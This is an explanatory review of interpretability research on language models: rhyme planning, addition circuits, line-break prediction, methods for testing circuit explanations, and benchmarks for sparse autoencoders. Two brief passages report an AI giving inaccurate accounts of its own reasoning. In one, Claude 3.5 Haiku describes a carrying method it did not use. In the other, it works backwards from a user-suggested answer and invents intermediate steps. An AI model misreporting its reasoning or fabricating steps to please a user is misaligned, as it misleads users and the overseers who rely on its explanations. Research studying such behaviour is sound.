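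In a broader comparison of paragraphs and their translations, the same features were active on both versions much more often in the middle layers than at the start or end of the model. English still had a special role, because the shared features for largeness often had stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages.

The graph leaves out an important step. The features for opposites seem to turn "small" into "large" partly by changing where attention heads attend, which the graph treats as fixed.

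### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet could improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word, or it could choose the last word first and write towards it. Lindsey and colleagues expected the model to improvise.

Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line-break token between the two lines, where features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also helped produce the earlier word "like", through features that respond to comparisons.

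When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model restructured the line to end in "habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, steering these features changed the last word only when done at the line break. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked the right features for the others, or the model may not always plan.

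In Sonnet 4.5, a lens swap had a similar effect. The model was about to end a line with "coming fight", and swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned word had influenced the word before it.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference between activations on lines with two different rhymes and added it at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. This alone doesn't show planning, because a model that looks back for the rhyme just before writing the rhyming word would react the same way.

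The words before the rhyme are better evidence of planning. After a line ending in "brick", steering Gemma2 9B towards words like "rain" changed the ending "every trick" to "sun and rain". Maar and colleagues then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the target rhyme more often than chance, and about as often as it recovered the original rhyme of an unsteered line, so the remaining words in the steered lines led towards the new rhyme.

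Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found less planning in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Their circuits look more like improvisation:

1. The model starts the second line with little influence from the rhyme.
2. Towards the end, features for being near the end of a line cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line.
3. The heads copy features for the rhyme's sound to the current position, where they promote words that rhyme.

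Steering the sound features at the end of the first line made the largest model produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% of the time it normally rhymes correctly. But the words the model wrote under steering did not make the new rhyme any more likely than the original words did. Differences between the tests may explain part of the disagreement with Maar and colleagues. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering it, so the model could still get the rhyme from that line whatever the second line contained.

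The Qwen models did plan over shorter distances. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" instead of "a", a model must somehow represent "accountant" in advance. Hanna and Ameisen found such features, and setting them to zero made the correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five on prompts that a model had got wrong made "an" more likely. The features had almost no effect when the right answer was "a", the more common article. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was correct.

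The location of the plan also differs between models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could read the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, but that only Gemma-3-27B used this information. They replaced the vector at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at layer 33 of 62 produced the other rhyme in 63% of samples. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, although replacing the vector at the rhyming word worked at every layer.

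In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carried the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Sending a changed rhyme through these heads alone made the model produce that rhyme in 57% of samples, which was 90% of the effect of replacing the whole vector. This result comes from only five pairs of prompts. Maar and colleagues traced the next stage in Gemma2 9B, which also uses the line break. Two heads in layers 30 and 31 accounted for 59–93% of the steering effect in four couplets, and MLP blocks in layers 30 to 39 turned the information these heads copied into specific words.

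Models can therefore write couplets without the circuit found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Size alone doesn't determine which method a model learns, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama doesn't use the line break. Nobody has explained why the models differ.

### Adding two numbers

People usually add 36 and 59 column by column and carry the one. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the correct answer, 95, by a different method, which Ameisen and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues worked out from its attribution graph. Two computations run in parallel:

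- **Size:** features for numbers close to 36 and 60 activate a feature for a sum close to 92.
- **Last digit:** features for a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Both results are needed to determine the answer. If the first is accurate to within five, the sum is between 87 and 97, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

To find out what each feature does, the researchers plotted its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for the last digit appears as a regular grid of points, and a feature for approximate size appears as a band. Labels based on these plots are much more reliable than labels based on a few examples.

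The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts that don't look like addition, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. The circuit covers more than sums written as "a + b =", but the researchers could not explain how the model detects that a citation calls for addition, or how it finds the two numbers.

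When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the usual method of carrying the one, which was not how it had computed the sum. It had learned to explain addition from text written by people.

Researchers studying open models disagree about whether such methods count as an algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), which follows addition through the layers of Llama 3 8B, describes two camps. One points to components that add up columns and pass on carries. The other attributes correct answers to a "bag of heuristics", many rules of thumb that each narrow down the result. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that language models solve such problems digit by digit. The circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku partly fits both accounts, since it computes the last digit exactly but estimates the size of the answer.

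In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), linear probes could recover the last digit from a small Llama model's activations, but the model's accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers. A model can represent a number well without having a procedure that works for any length, although the probes could not fully separate problems of representation from problems of procedure. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama also uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as the months.

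### Deciding where to break a line

Many texts in a model's training data have a fixed line width, so predicting the next token sometimes means predicting a line break. The model receives tokens rather than characters, and it isn't given the width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

In one of their prompts, the lines were at most 50 characters wide, the current line had 42 characters, and the next word was "aluminum" followed by a full stop. With the space before it, that needs ten more characters, so the model has to start a new line. It does this in four steps:

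1. **Count the characters so far.** Five heads in the first layer estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters each, and correct for unusually short or long tokens. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate.
2. **Measure the width.** Similar heads count the characters between earlier line breaks.
3. **Compare the two.** Several "boundary heads" attend to the previous line break when the count is slightly below the width. Their combined output represents the number of characters left.
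4. **Check the next word.** At about 90% of the model's depth, the number of characters left and the length of the likely next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can therefore separate words that fit from words that don't.

The researchers tested the first step by replacing the part of the activation that represents the count with its average value for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line. Removing that part made predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break.

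Their most convincing test used the explanation to find a new kind of error. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" can mark where to start measuring a line, and some counting heads attend to it. The researchers inserted "@@" into the prompt about aluminium without changing the line's length. The heads then attended partly to "@@", and the model became much less likely to predict the line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tested had only a moderate effect.

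### Why a single direction is not enough

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found that the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and that six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe predicts the count after the second layer with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. This result seems to support the simplest representation, which would use one direction and a longer vector for higher counts, but the probe measured only the curve's projection onto a line.

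A curve makes the comparison in the third step possible. An attention head compares two vectors with a dot product. If the count c and the width w both lay along one direction, that product would be proportional to c × w. For a count of 45, c × w is 2,250 with a width of 50 and 4,500 with a width of 100. The head would therefore attend more strongly when 55 characters are left than when the line is nearly full.

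Now put both quantities on a circle, with 2 degrees per character, and let the head rotate the count by another 10 degrees. The dot product is then

cos(2c + 10 − 2w)

with the angle in degrees. For a count of 45 and a width of 50, the angle is 0 and the result is 1, the highest possible value. For a width of 100, the angle is −100 degrees and the result is −0.17. The head therefore attends most strongly when five characters are left, whatever the width.

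A plain circle would place neighbouring counts too close together, since neighbours 2 degrees apart would have a cosine similarity of 0.9994. Extra dimensions let the curve bend more, which spreads the counts out. Longer vectors would not help much, because normalisation removes most differences in length. A single boundary head gives similar outputs at some different distances, such as 5 and 17 characters, so the model combines several heads with different rotations.

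Sparse dictionaries break this curve into pieces. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found ten features for the count, each active over a range such as 35–55 or 45–65 characters. The features are real in that they reconstruct the curve well and dictionaries of different sizes learned similar ones. But if ten features for the count interact with ten for the width, a reader has to examine 100 pairs to learn what a single rotation does. The researchers call this extra work a "complexity tax".

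They still needed the features to find the curve. They first tried probes and patching without the features and made little progress, because they didn't know which quantities the model represented or at which tokens. The geometric description works best for quantities that researchers can already measure, such as length. It is much less clear what curve to look for with a concept like Texas.

Curved representations are clearer in some cases than in others. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. They found similar curves when the model could compute the quantity from the identity of nearby tokens, but less orderly representations when it had to combine information from several positions or infer the quantity from meaning. This is a little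 surprising, because counting characters in a line also requires information from many positions. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

Parts of the line-break circuit also remain unexplained, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, what it does when the width changes, and how it handles words of more than one token.

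### What a model can do without the J-space

The J-lens would not have found the line-break circuit. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a wrapped text, no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. The model can therefore use the same information with or without the J-space, depending on the task.

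To test which other abilities depend on the J-space, the researchers again ablated the ten strongest J-lens directions while Sonnet 4.5 worked on fourteen tasks. They left in place the directions for words the model was likely to output next, because removing those would damage almost any answer.

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even at the strongest setting | Multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment, judging grammar |
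| Scores well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5 | Multi-step questions, trivia, analogies, translation, summaries, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |
| Large when answering directly, much smaller with written steps | School maths problems |

The tasks in the first row, such as classifying a review or finding an answer in a passage, require the model to work out how words relate to each other, and it can evidently do most of this without the ten directions. An explanation based only on J-lens readouts would leave this processing out. The features outside the J-space are mostly for syntax and other low-level bookkeeping, but this can involve several steps, as the line-break circuit shows.

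Neither difficulty nor the distinction between language and facts fully explains which tasks suffered. Multiple-choice questions and trivia both test knowledge, but the ablation impaired only trivia. This may be because a multiple-choice question includes the correct answer, which the model might recognise even with a damaged representation. The unaffected tasks might also depend on directions that the ablation left in place, since it removed only ten at a time and the J-space usually has about 25 in use.

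Written steps protected the maths scores, but they can't replace an explanation of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku started from an answer the user had suggested and worked backwards to invent an intermediate result that would lead to it.

Studies of reasoning in open models have so far located important components more often than they have explained a whole chain of reasoning steps. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attention heads of Gemma3 12B by how much they seemed to combine information and how much they seemed to preserve it. Removing the heads that ranked highest for combining information reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing those that ranked highest for preserving it reduced accuracy least. This identifies heads that matter for reasoning but not the steps they carry out. Hanna and Ameisen note that circuit research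 on open models with more than 8 billion parameters is still rare, partly because few large models have public transcoders.

### How far the explanations reach

The five cases differ in how many steps they explain, how widely researchers have tested them and which parts of the model they identify.

| Case | Explained chain | Prompts tested | Parts identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step recall | City, state, capital | A few graphs, then swaps on 50 prompts | Groups of features and J-lens directions |
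| Opposites | Word, operation and language lead to the answer | A few words in three languages | Groups of features |
| Rhyme | Sound, candidate word, wording of the line | 25 poems in Claude, ten rhymes across 23 open models | Groups of features, five heads in Gemma-3-27B |
| Addition | Approximate size and last digit lead to the sum | Feature activity on 10,000 sums, graphs for a few | Groups of features |
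| Line breaks | Token lengths, count, characters left, break | Prose at 28 line widths | Eleven counting heads, several boundary heads, a six-dimensional curve |

The explanations of addition and line breaking have the broadest support because researchers could vary the numbers or the line width automatically and knew the right answer each time. It is much harder to vary "the state containing Dallas" in the same way.

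Line breaking also has the longest chain, but much of it is close to the input or the output. The model counts characters in its first two layers and makes the final decision at about 90% of its depth. The explanation takes the next word as given. In the example, a feature that promotes "aluminum" supplies the word's length. The researchers did not trace how the model arrived at that word, which is the part of the prediction that depends on what the text means.

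## How can a proposed explanation be tested?

The explanation of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku passed an unusually hard test by leading researchers to a previously unknown error. More often, researchers remove or isolate the parts of the model named in an explanation and measure the effect on its behaviour. These results can be misleading, particularly in the deeper layers.

### Necessity and sufficiency

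Let M measure how well the model performs a task, for example the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. Barez and colleagues then define

necessity = 1 − M(model without the circuit) / M(whole model)

sufficiency = M(circuit alone) / M(whole model)

A part can score 100% on necessity and 0% on sufficiency, or the reverse. The Michael Jordan neuron, ReLU(m + j − 1), outputs 1 if it receives both names and 0 otherwise. The first name is therefore fully necessary but not at all sufficient, since the neuron outputs 0 when it receives only that name. Suppose instead that two attention heads, A and B, can each find the right answer, and that the model succeeds if at least one of them does. Head A is fully sufficient, but its necessity is 0 because B can still find the answer when A is removed.

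Wang and colleagues, who found the circuit of 26 heads for indirect objects in GPT-2 small, used three criteria that take such backups into account:

- Faithfulness: the circuit alone performs about as well as the whole model.
- Completeness: if we remove any set of the circuit's parts from both the circuit and the whole model, the two still perform about equally well.
- Minimality: for every part, there is some set of other parts whose removal makes that part matter.

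In the example with two heads, a circuit that contains only A is faithful but not complete. If we remove A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails but the model still succeeds. The circuit that contains both A and B is complete. It is also minimal, because A matters once B is removed.

Nobody can fully check the completeness of a large circuit, because there are too many possible sets of parts to remove. A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶, or about 67 million, such sets, and one of 200 neurons has about 10⁶⁰. Arora and colleagues use "completeness" differently, for the share of a behaviour that remains without the circuit, and in attribution graphs it means the share of the inputs to nodes that the graph explains.

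According to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

### What to put in place of a removed part

The scores also depend on what replaces the removed activations. Suppose M is the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome", and two components add to it. Component A always adds 2. Component B adds 3 on prompts about Paris and −3 on an equal number of prompts about Rome, so its average contribution is 0. On a prompt about Paris, M is 5.

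| Test on the Paris prompt | Replace with zero | Replace with the average | Replace with values from a Rome prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity of A | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Necessity of B | 60% | 60% | 120% |
| Sufficiency of B | 60% | 100% | 100% |

A seems to matter nearly as much as B when we use zeros, but B explains everything when we use averages. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. A raises the score of "Paris" but carries no information about which city the prompt describes. The Rome value gives 120% because it removes B's support for "Paris" and also makes the model prefer "Rome".

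The average depends on the texts as well. If we averaged only over prompts about Paris, B's average would be 3, and replacing B with it would change nothing. The average can also be a value that B never takes. B is always 3 or −3, so replacing it with an average of 0 could give later layers an input unlike any they received in training.

The same choice affects a common score for sparse autoencoders:

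share of loss recovered = (loss after ablation − loss with the SAE) / (loss after ablation − normal loss)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.0 and the loss with the SAE is 2.4. If setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 10, the SAE recovers 95% of that increase. If replacing them with their average raises the loss only to 4, the same SAE recovers 80%.

Two other tests check what an activation represents. In an interchange intervention, researchers use activation patching to check whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts, as it did when they replaced the Texas features with California ones. In causal scrubbing, they replace activations with others that the explanation treats as equivalent. For instance, if a group of heads only counts the characters in a line, replacing their activations with those from a different line of the same length should not change the prediction.

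### Later layers can hide the damage

The backup name movers in GPT-2 are an example of self-repair, in which later components make up for a missing one. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the right answer's score, and when we remove it, a later head adds 2 points more than usual. The score falls by only 1 point, so the ablation shows only a third of the head's contribution.

McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another often compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They also found late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the leading candidate for the next token. After an ablation, these layers can lower that score less, which softens the ablation's effect. The Hydra effect also appeared in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off units during training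 and could teach a model to keep backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. The models usually compensated for only part of the lost effect, though they sometimes overcorrected, and the amount varied greatly between prompts. Some of this self-repair came from the final normalisation. Removing a head can shorten the residual-stream vector, and normalisation then scales up all the other contributions. This rescaling alone could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect.

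Self-repair is a bigger problem for components with many layers after them. A head in layer 20 of an 80-layer model has 60 later layers that could compensate, while a head in the last layer has little after it besides that layer's MLP block and the final normalisation. Researchers can measure a head's direct effect by holding later components at their original values, but this leaves out the head's indirect effect through them. In the two-number model, the indirect effect was the larger part of attention's effect.

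### Small errors add up

Replacing one layer of a model with an explanation is easier than replacing every layer. For example, if researchers replaced each of 50 layers with an approximation that kept 98% of the behaviour, and the losses compounded, about 36% of the behaviour (0.98⁵⁰) would remain. To keep 90%, each approximation would have to keep about 99.8%.

Real losses don't have to multiply like this, because later layers may correct some errors or amplify an error that crosses a threshold. But the example shows why good results on single layers don't guarantee a good explanation of a deep model. Ameisen and colleagues' full replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which under the same simple rule would correspond to keeping about 96% per layer. The error nodes in attribution graphs stop errors from building up, but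 only by leaving part of the computation unexplained.

### Different explanations can fit equally well

In the example with heads A and B, a circuit containing only A and one containing only B are both faithful, so a researcher who found either could report it as the explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely, and circuits are often not identifiable.

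Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, different algorithms could match the same network. They suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary if the goal is only to predict and control the network.

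Interchange interventions can't confirm an explanation if researchers have too much freedom in defining the activations they swap. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their mappings achieved perfect scores when matching an algorithm for the indirect-object task to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Most of the interventions in earlier sections use linear directions, which allow much less freedom.

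### Checks with random networks and random features

Random weights are also a useful check on SAEs. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the normal models with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. As a further control, they gave the trained models a new random vector for every token, so even two occurrences of the same word had different vectors.

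For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features and used them to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for random models as for trained ones, while the random-token control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random models was larger in the smallest models. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap in their one-layer model.

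One explanation is that a random network preserves patterns already present in text. A feature that responds only to "serendipity" is easy to describe, even if the model has learned nothing about the word. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in deeper layers, while in random models they responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. The usual scores did not reflect this difference, which matters especially for explaining the deeper layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score cannot establish that SAEs learn something from trained models, but they do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from them.

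In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the SAE instead of the model. They started with artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

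In another test, SAEs were trained on Gemma 2 2B with each feature's direction forced to stay close to its random starting point. They scored almost as well as normal SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on detecting concepts with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

However, those features were only partly random. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. If the model's true feature is perpendicular to the starting direction, turning that far towards it gives a similarity of 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The SAEs could therefore still learn a great deal. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and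 fact editing got worse, but detection with a single feature stayed close to normal. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the scores rather than a verdict against SAEs.

### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

If SAEs find the features a model uses, those features should be good for detecting concepts and changing the model's behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from existing descriptions of SAE features, and a language model wrote texts with and without each concept.

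For detection, the score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The response's overall score is their harmonic mean, which is 0 if any rating is 0.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
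|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (further training of a few added weights) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

The difference in means is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It beat the SAEs on both tasks with only 144 example texts per concept. When Wu and colleagues used the same texts to choose the best SAE feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so inaccurate descriptions caused much of the SAEs' poor detection. But counting words did about as well, which suggests that the detection task was too easy to show the value of more abstract features.

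Choosing features by how well they detect a concept did not improve steering. The likely reason, according to *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), is that many features respond to a concept in the input but have little effect on the output. Features worked much better for steering when the words they promoted most strongly matched their actual effect on the output.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They matched SAE features in Gemma 2 9B to topic tags on Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". In several forums, steering with these features came close to AxBench's LoRA result but still trailed prompting. Omitting the check on a feature's output made little difference. The comparison isn't quite equal, because they kept the 50 best pairs of features and tags, while AxBench started with a given list of concepts. Prompting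 also scored higher on the new tags than on the old descriptions, so the tags may have been easier. This is good evidence that some SAE features steer well, but someone who needs a particular concept may not find a good feature for it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that picking the features with the highest statistical scores isn't the best way to steer.

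Results on detection have been less favourable to SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising harmful intent in kinds of prompts absent from training. Partly because of this result, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for difficult settings where SAEs should have an advantage. SAEs did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that they had wanted SAEs to succeed, but promising results kept disappearing when they found a strong enough simple method for comparison.

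These comparisons favour supervised methods in one respect, since a probe or a difference in means requires researchers to know which concept they are looking for, and the benchmark supplies a fixed list of concepts. It therefore can't measure how much SAEs help researchers find out what to look for, an advantage that Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In the work on line breaks, for instance, researchers learned from sparse features which quantities to look for.

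### Shared benchmarks and standards

SAEBench is a standard set of tests meant to show which SAE designs are better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated these tests and advises against using two of them. One removes the features most closely tied to a category, such as a profession, and checks whether a probe for that category loses more accuracy than probes for other categories. The other removes features tied to a misleading clue, such as gender in a classifier of professions. When 500 features were removed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training made the SAEs worse.

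The remaining tests could tell very different SAEs apart but often failed to distinguish similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starts. Only 7 of 34 measures showed a difference between variants that was clearly larger than the noise, and four of those measured only reconstruction. Researchers who compare similar designs using a single run of each may therefore choose one because of chance differences. The most reliable test of a feature's content used 113 datasets, compared with 5 in the older version, so more data may improve the other tests too.

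The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025, separately tests methods for finding circuits and methods for finding the variables a model uses, across four tasks and five models. In the original results, the best methods for finding circuits either estimated each component's effect from gradients or learned which connections to keep. The best method for finding variables learned directions from examples of how an interchange intervention should change the answer. SAE features did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation vector.

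Barez and colleagues propose that researchers report results on five questions instead of choosing the most flattering one:

| Dimension | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match real effects? | Compare predicted and measured effects of ablations |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Count the prompts on which the circuit matters |
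| Stability | Does the finding survive irrelevant changes? | Repeat with new random seeds and rephrased prompts |
| Causal validity | Is the circuit necessary, sufficient and specific? | Remove or isolate it, and check other behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Have people predict the model's behaviour with and without it |

Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing every circuit with random sets of components of the same size. If removing 200 random neurons did as much damage as removing a 200-neuron circuit, the circuit's necessity score would mean little. The last dimension takes the most resources to test because it requires human studies, and they admit that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large projects. They also have no principled thresholds for success, and a method that does well on factual recall may fail on reasoning.

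Chris Potts, who co-wrote AxBench, argues that shared tests help new ideas get judged fairly. Without them, he thinks, popular groups attract attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. He accepts that benchmarks can also encourage researchers to refine old methods instead of trying new ones. But AxBench took only a few months and a small budget, so a well-funded company could produce new tests often. Potts also recommends testing whether an explanation still works on new cases, to guard against structure that a powerful method would find even in a random network. This is impossible when researchers have used every relevant example to find the explanation.

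## What stops explanations from covering a whole large model?

Most explanations that pass tests like these cover one behaviour on a limited set of prompts. Several obstacles make it hard to extend them to everything a large model does, and researchers have made more progress on some than on others.

### The cost of a dictionary

Neurons come with the model, but researchers have to train sparse autoencoders and transcoders. Cross-layer transcoders cost the most, because each feature has a separate output vector for every layer it can write to. Features in the first of L layers write to L layers, those in the second write to L − 1, and so on. The number of blocks of write weights is therefore

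L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1)/2

A cross-layer transcoder has 171 blocks of write weights for 18 layers and 5,050 for 100 layers. The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied needs only 153, because its first layer has no MLP. Suppose a 100-layer model has a 10,000-dimensional residual stream and we want 100,000 features per layer. Each block then has a billion weights, so a cross-layer transcoder needs about 5 trillion write weights. Separate transcoders for each layer would need 100 billion.

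Even for small models, the transcoder can be much larger than the model. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a run on Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features per layer. The model has 16 layers and 2,048 dimensions, so the transcoder has about 18 billion write weights, roughly 15 times the model's parameter count. Training took 17.6 hours on eight Nvidia H100s, and the transcoder explained about 75% of the variance.

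*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tried to reduce the computing resources needed to train cross-layer transcoders. Their software skips inactive features, so computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. The number of weights still grows with the square, and the team had to spread them over many devices. To save training time, they started from dictionaries already trained on single layers. They released single-layer dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest, with 270 million and 1 billion. For the other three, the closest substitute is a dictionary that covers four layers at once. Neuronpedia lists an open cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, which is slightly larger than the two smallest Gemma 3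 models.

The largest dictionaries described so far have 34 million features for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and 30 million for all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope collection has over 30 million features in total across more than 400 autoencoders. Training the collection took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes of activations, although most of the autoencoders were for models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

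Smaller projects can need far less compute. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes five transcoders trained on all layers of Gemma 3 4B in about 140 GPU-hours. It also concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, part of the training only recovers neurons that the model already had.

Collecting activations is no longer a serious obstacle, even for very large models. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters.

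### More active neurons in larger models

Researchers can avoid training a dictionary by studying neurons directly, but larger models use more neurons at once. The most direct count comes from inneratom-ai, in the little-known November 2026 post that disputed some of Goodfire's figures. Like Goodfire, inneratom-ai kept only the strongest neurons for each token and allowed a 2.9% rise in prediction loss, but it covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters.

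In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number needed per token rose about sixfold in Qwen3 and only 1.4-fold in Granite, whose models covered a much narrower range of sizes.

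*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025), a more thorough study with a different method, supports this pattern. The team also kept only the strongest activations, but they measured accuracy on nine tasks instead of prediction loss. They looked for the largest share of neurons they could remove while the model kept at least 99% of its accuracy. The counts below are the remaining share multiplied by each model's number of neurons.

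| Model | MLP neurons | Share needed | Number needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 180,000 | 50% | 89,000 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 348,000 | 41% | 144,000 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 737,000 | 31% | 225,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1,333,000 | 26% | 345,000 |

By the same calculation, the number of neurons rises steadily across three Llama models, from 73,000 to 221,000. In Qwen2.5, the number falls slightly at two of the five increases in model size, but it is still almost ten times as high in the largest model as in the smallest.

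Both studies select neurons by activation strength, and a better selection method might need fewer neurons. The number needed may also depend on a layer's depth. In LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by gradually refining a whole passage, Szatkowski and colleagues could remove slightly fewer neurons from the middle layers than from the earliest and latest ones.

These counts are for preserving everything the model does with a token. Arora and colleagues accounted for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with only a few hundred neurons. The growing counts are therefore a much bigger problem for explaining the whole model than for explaining one behaviour, though nobody has shown that circuits for single behaviours stay this small in the largest models.

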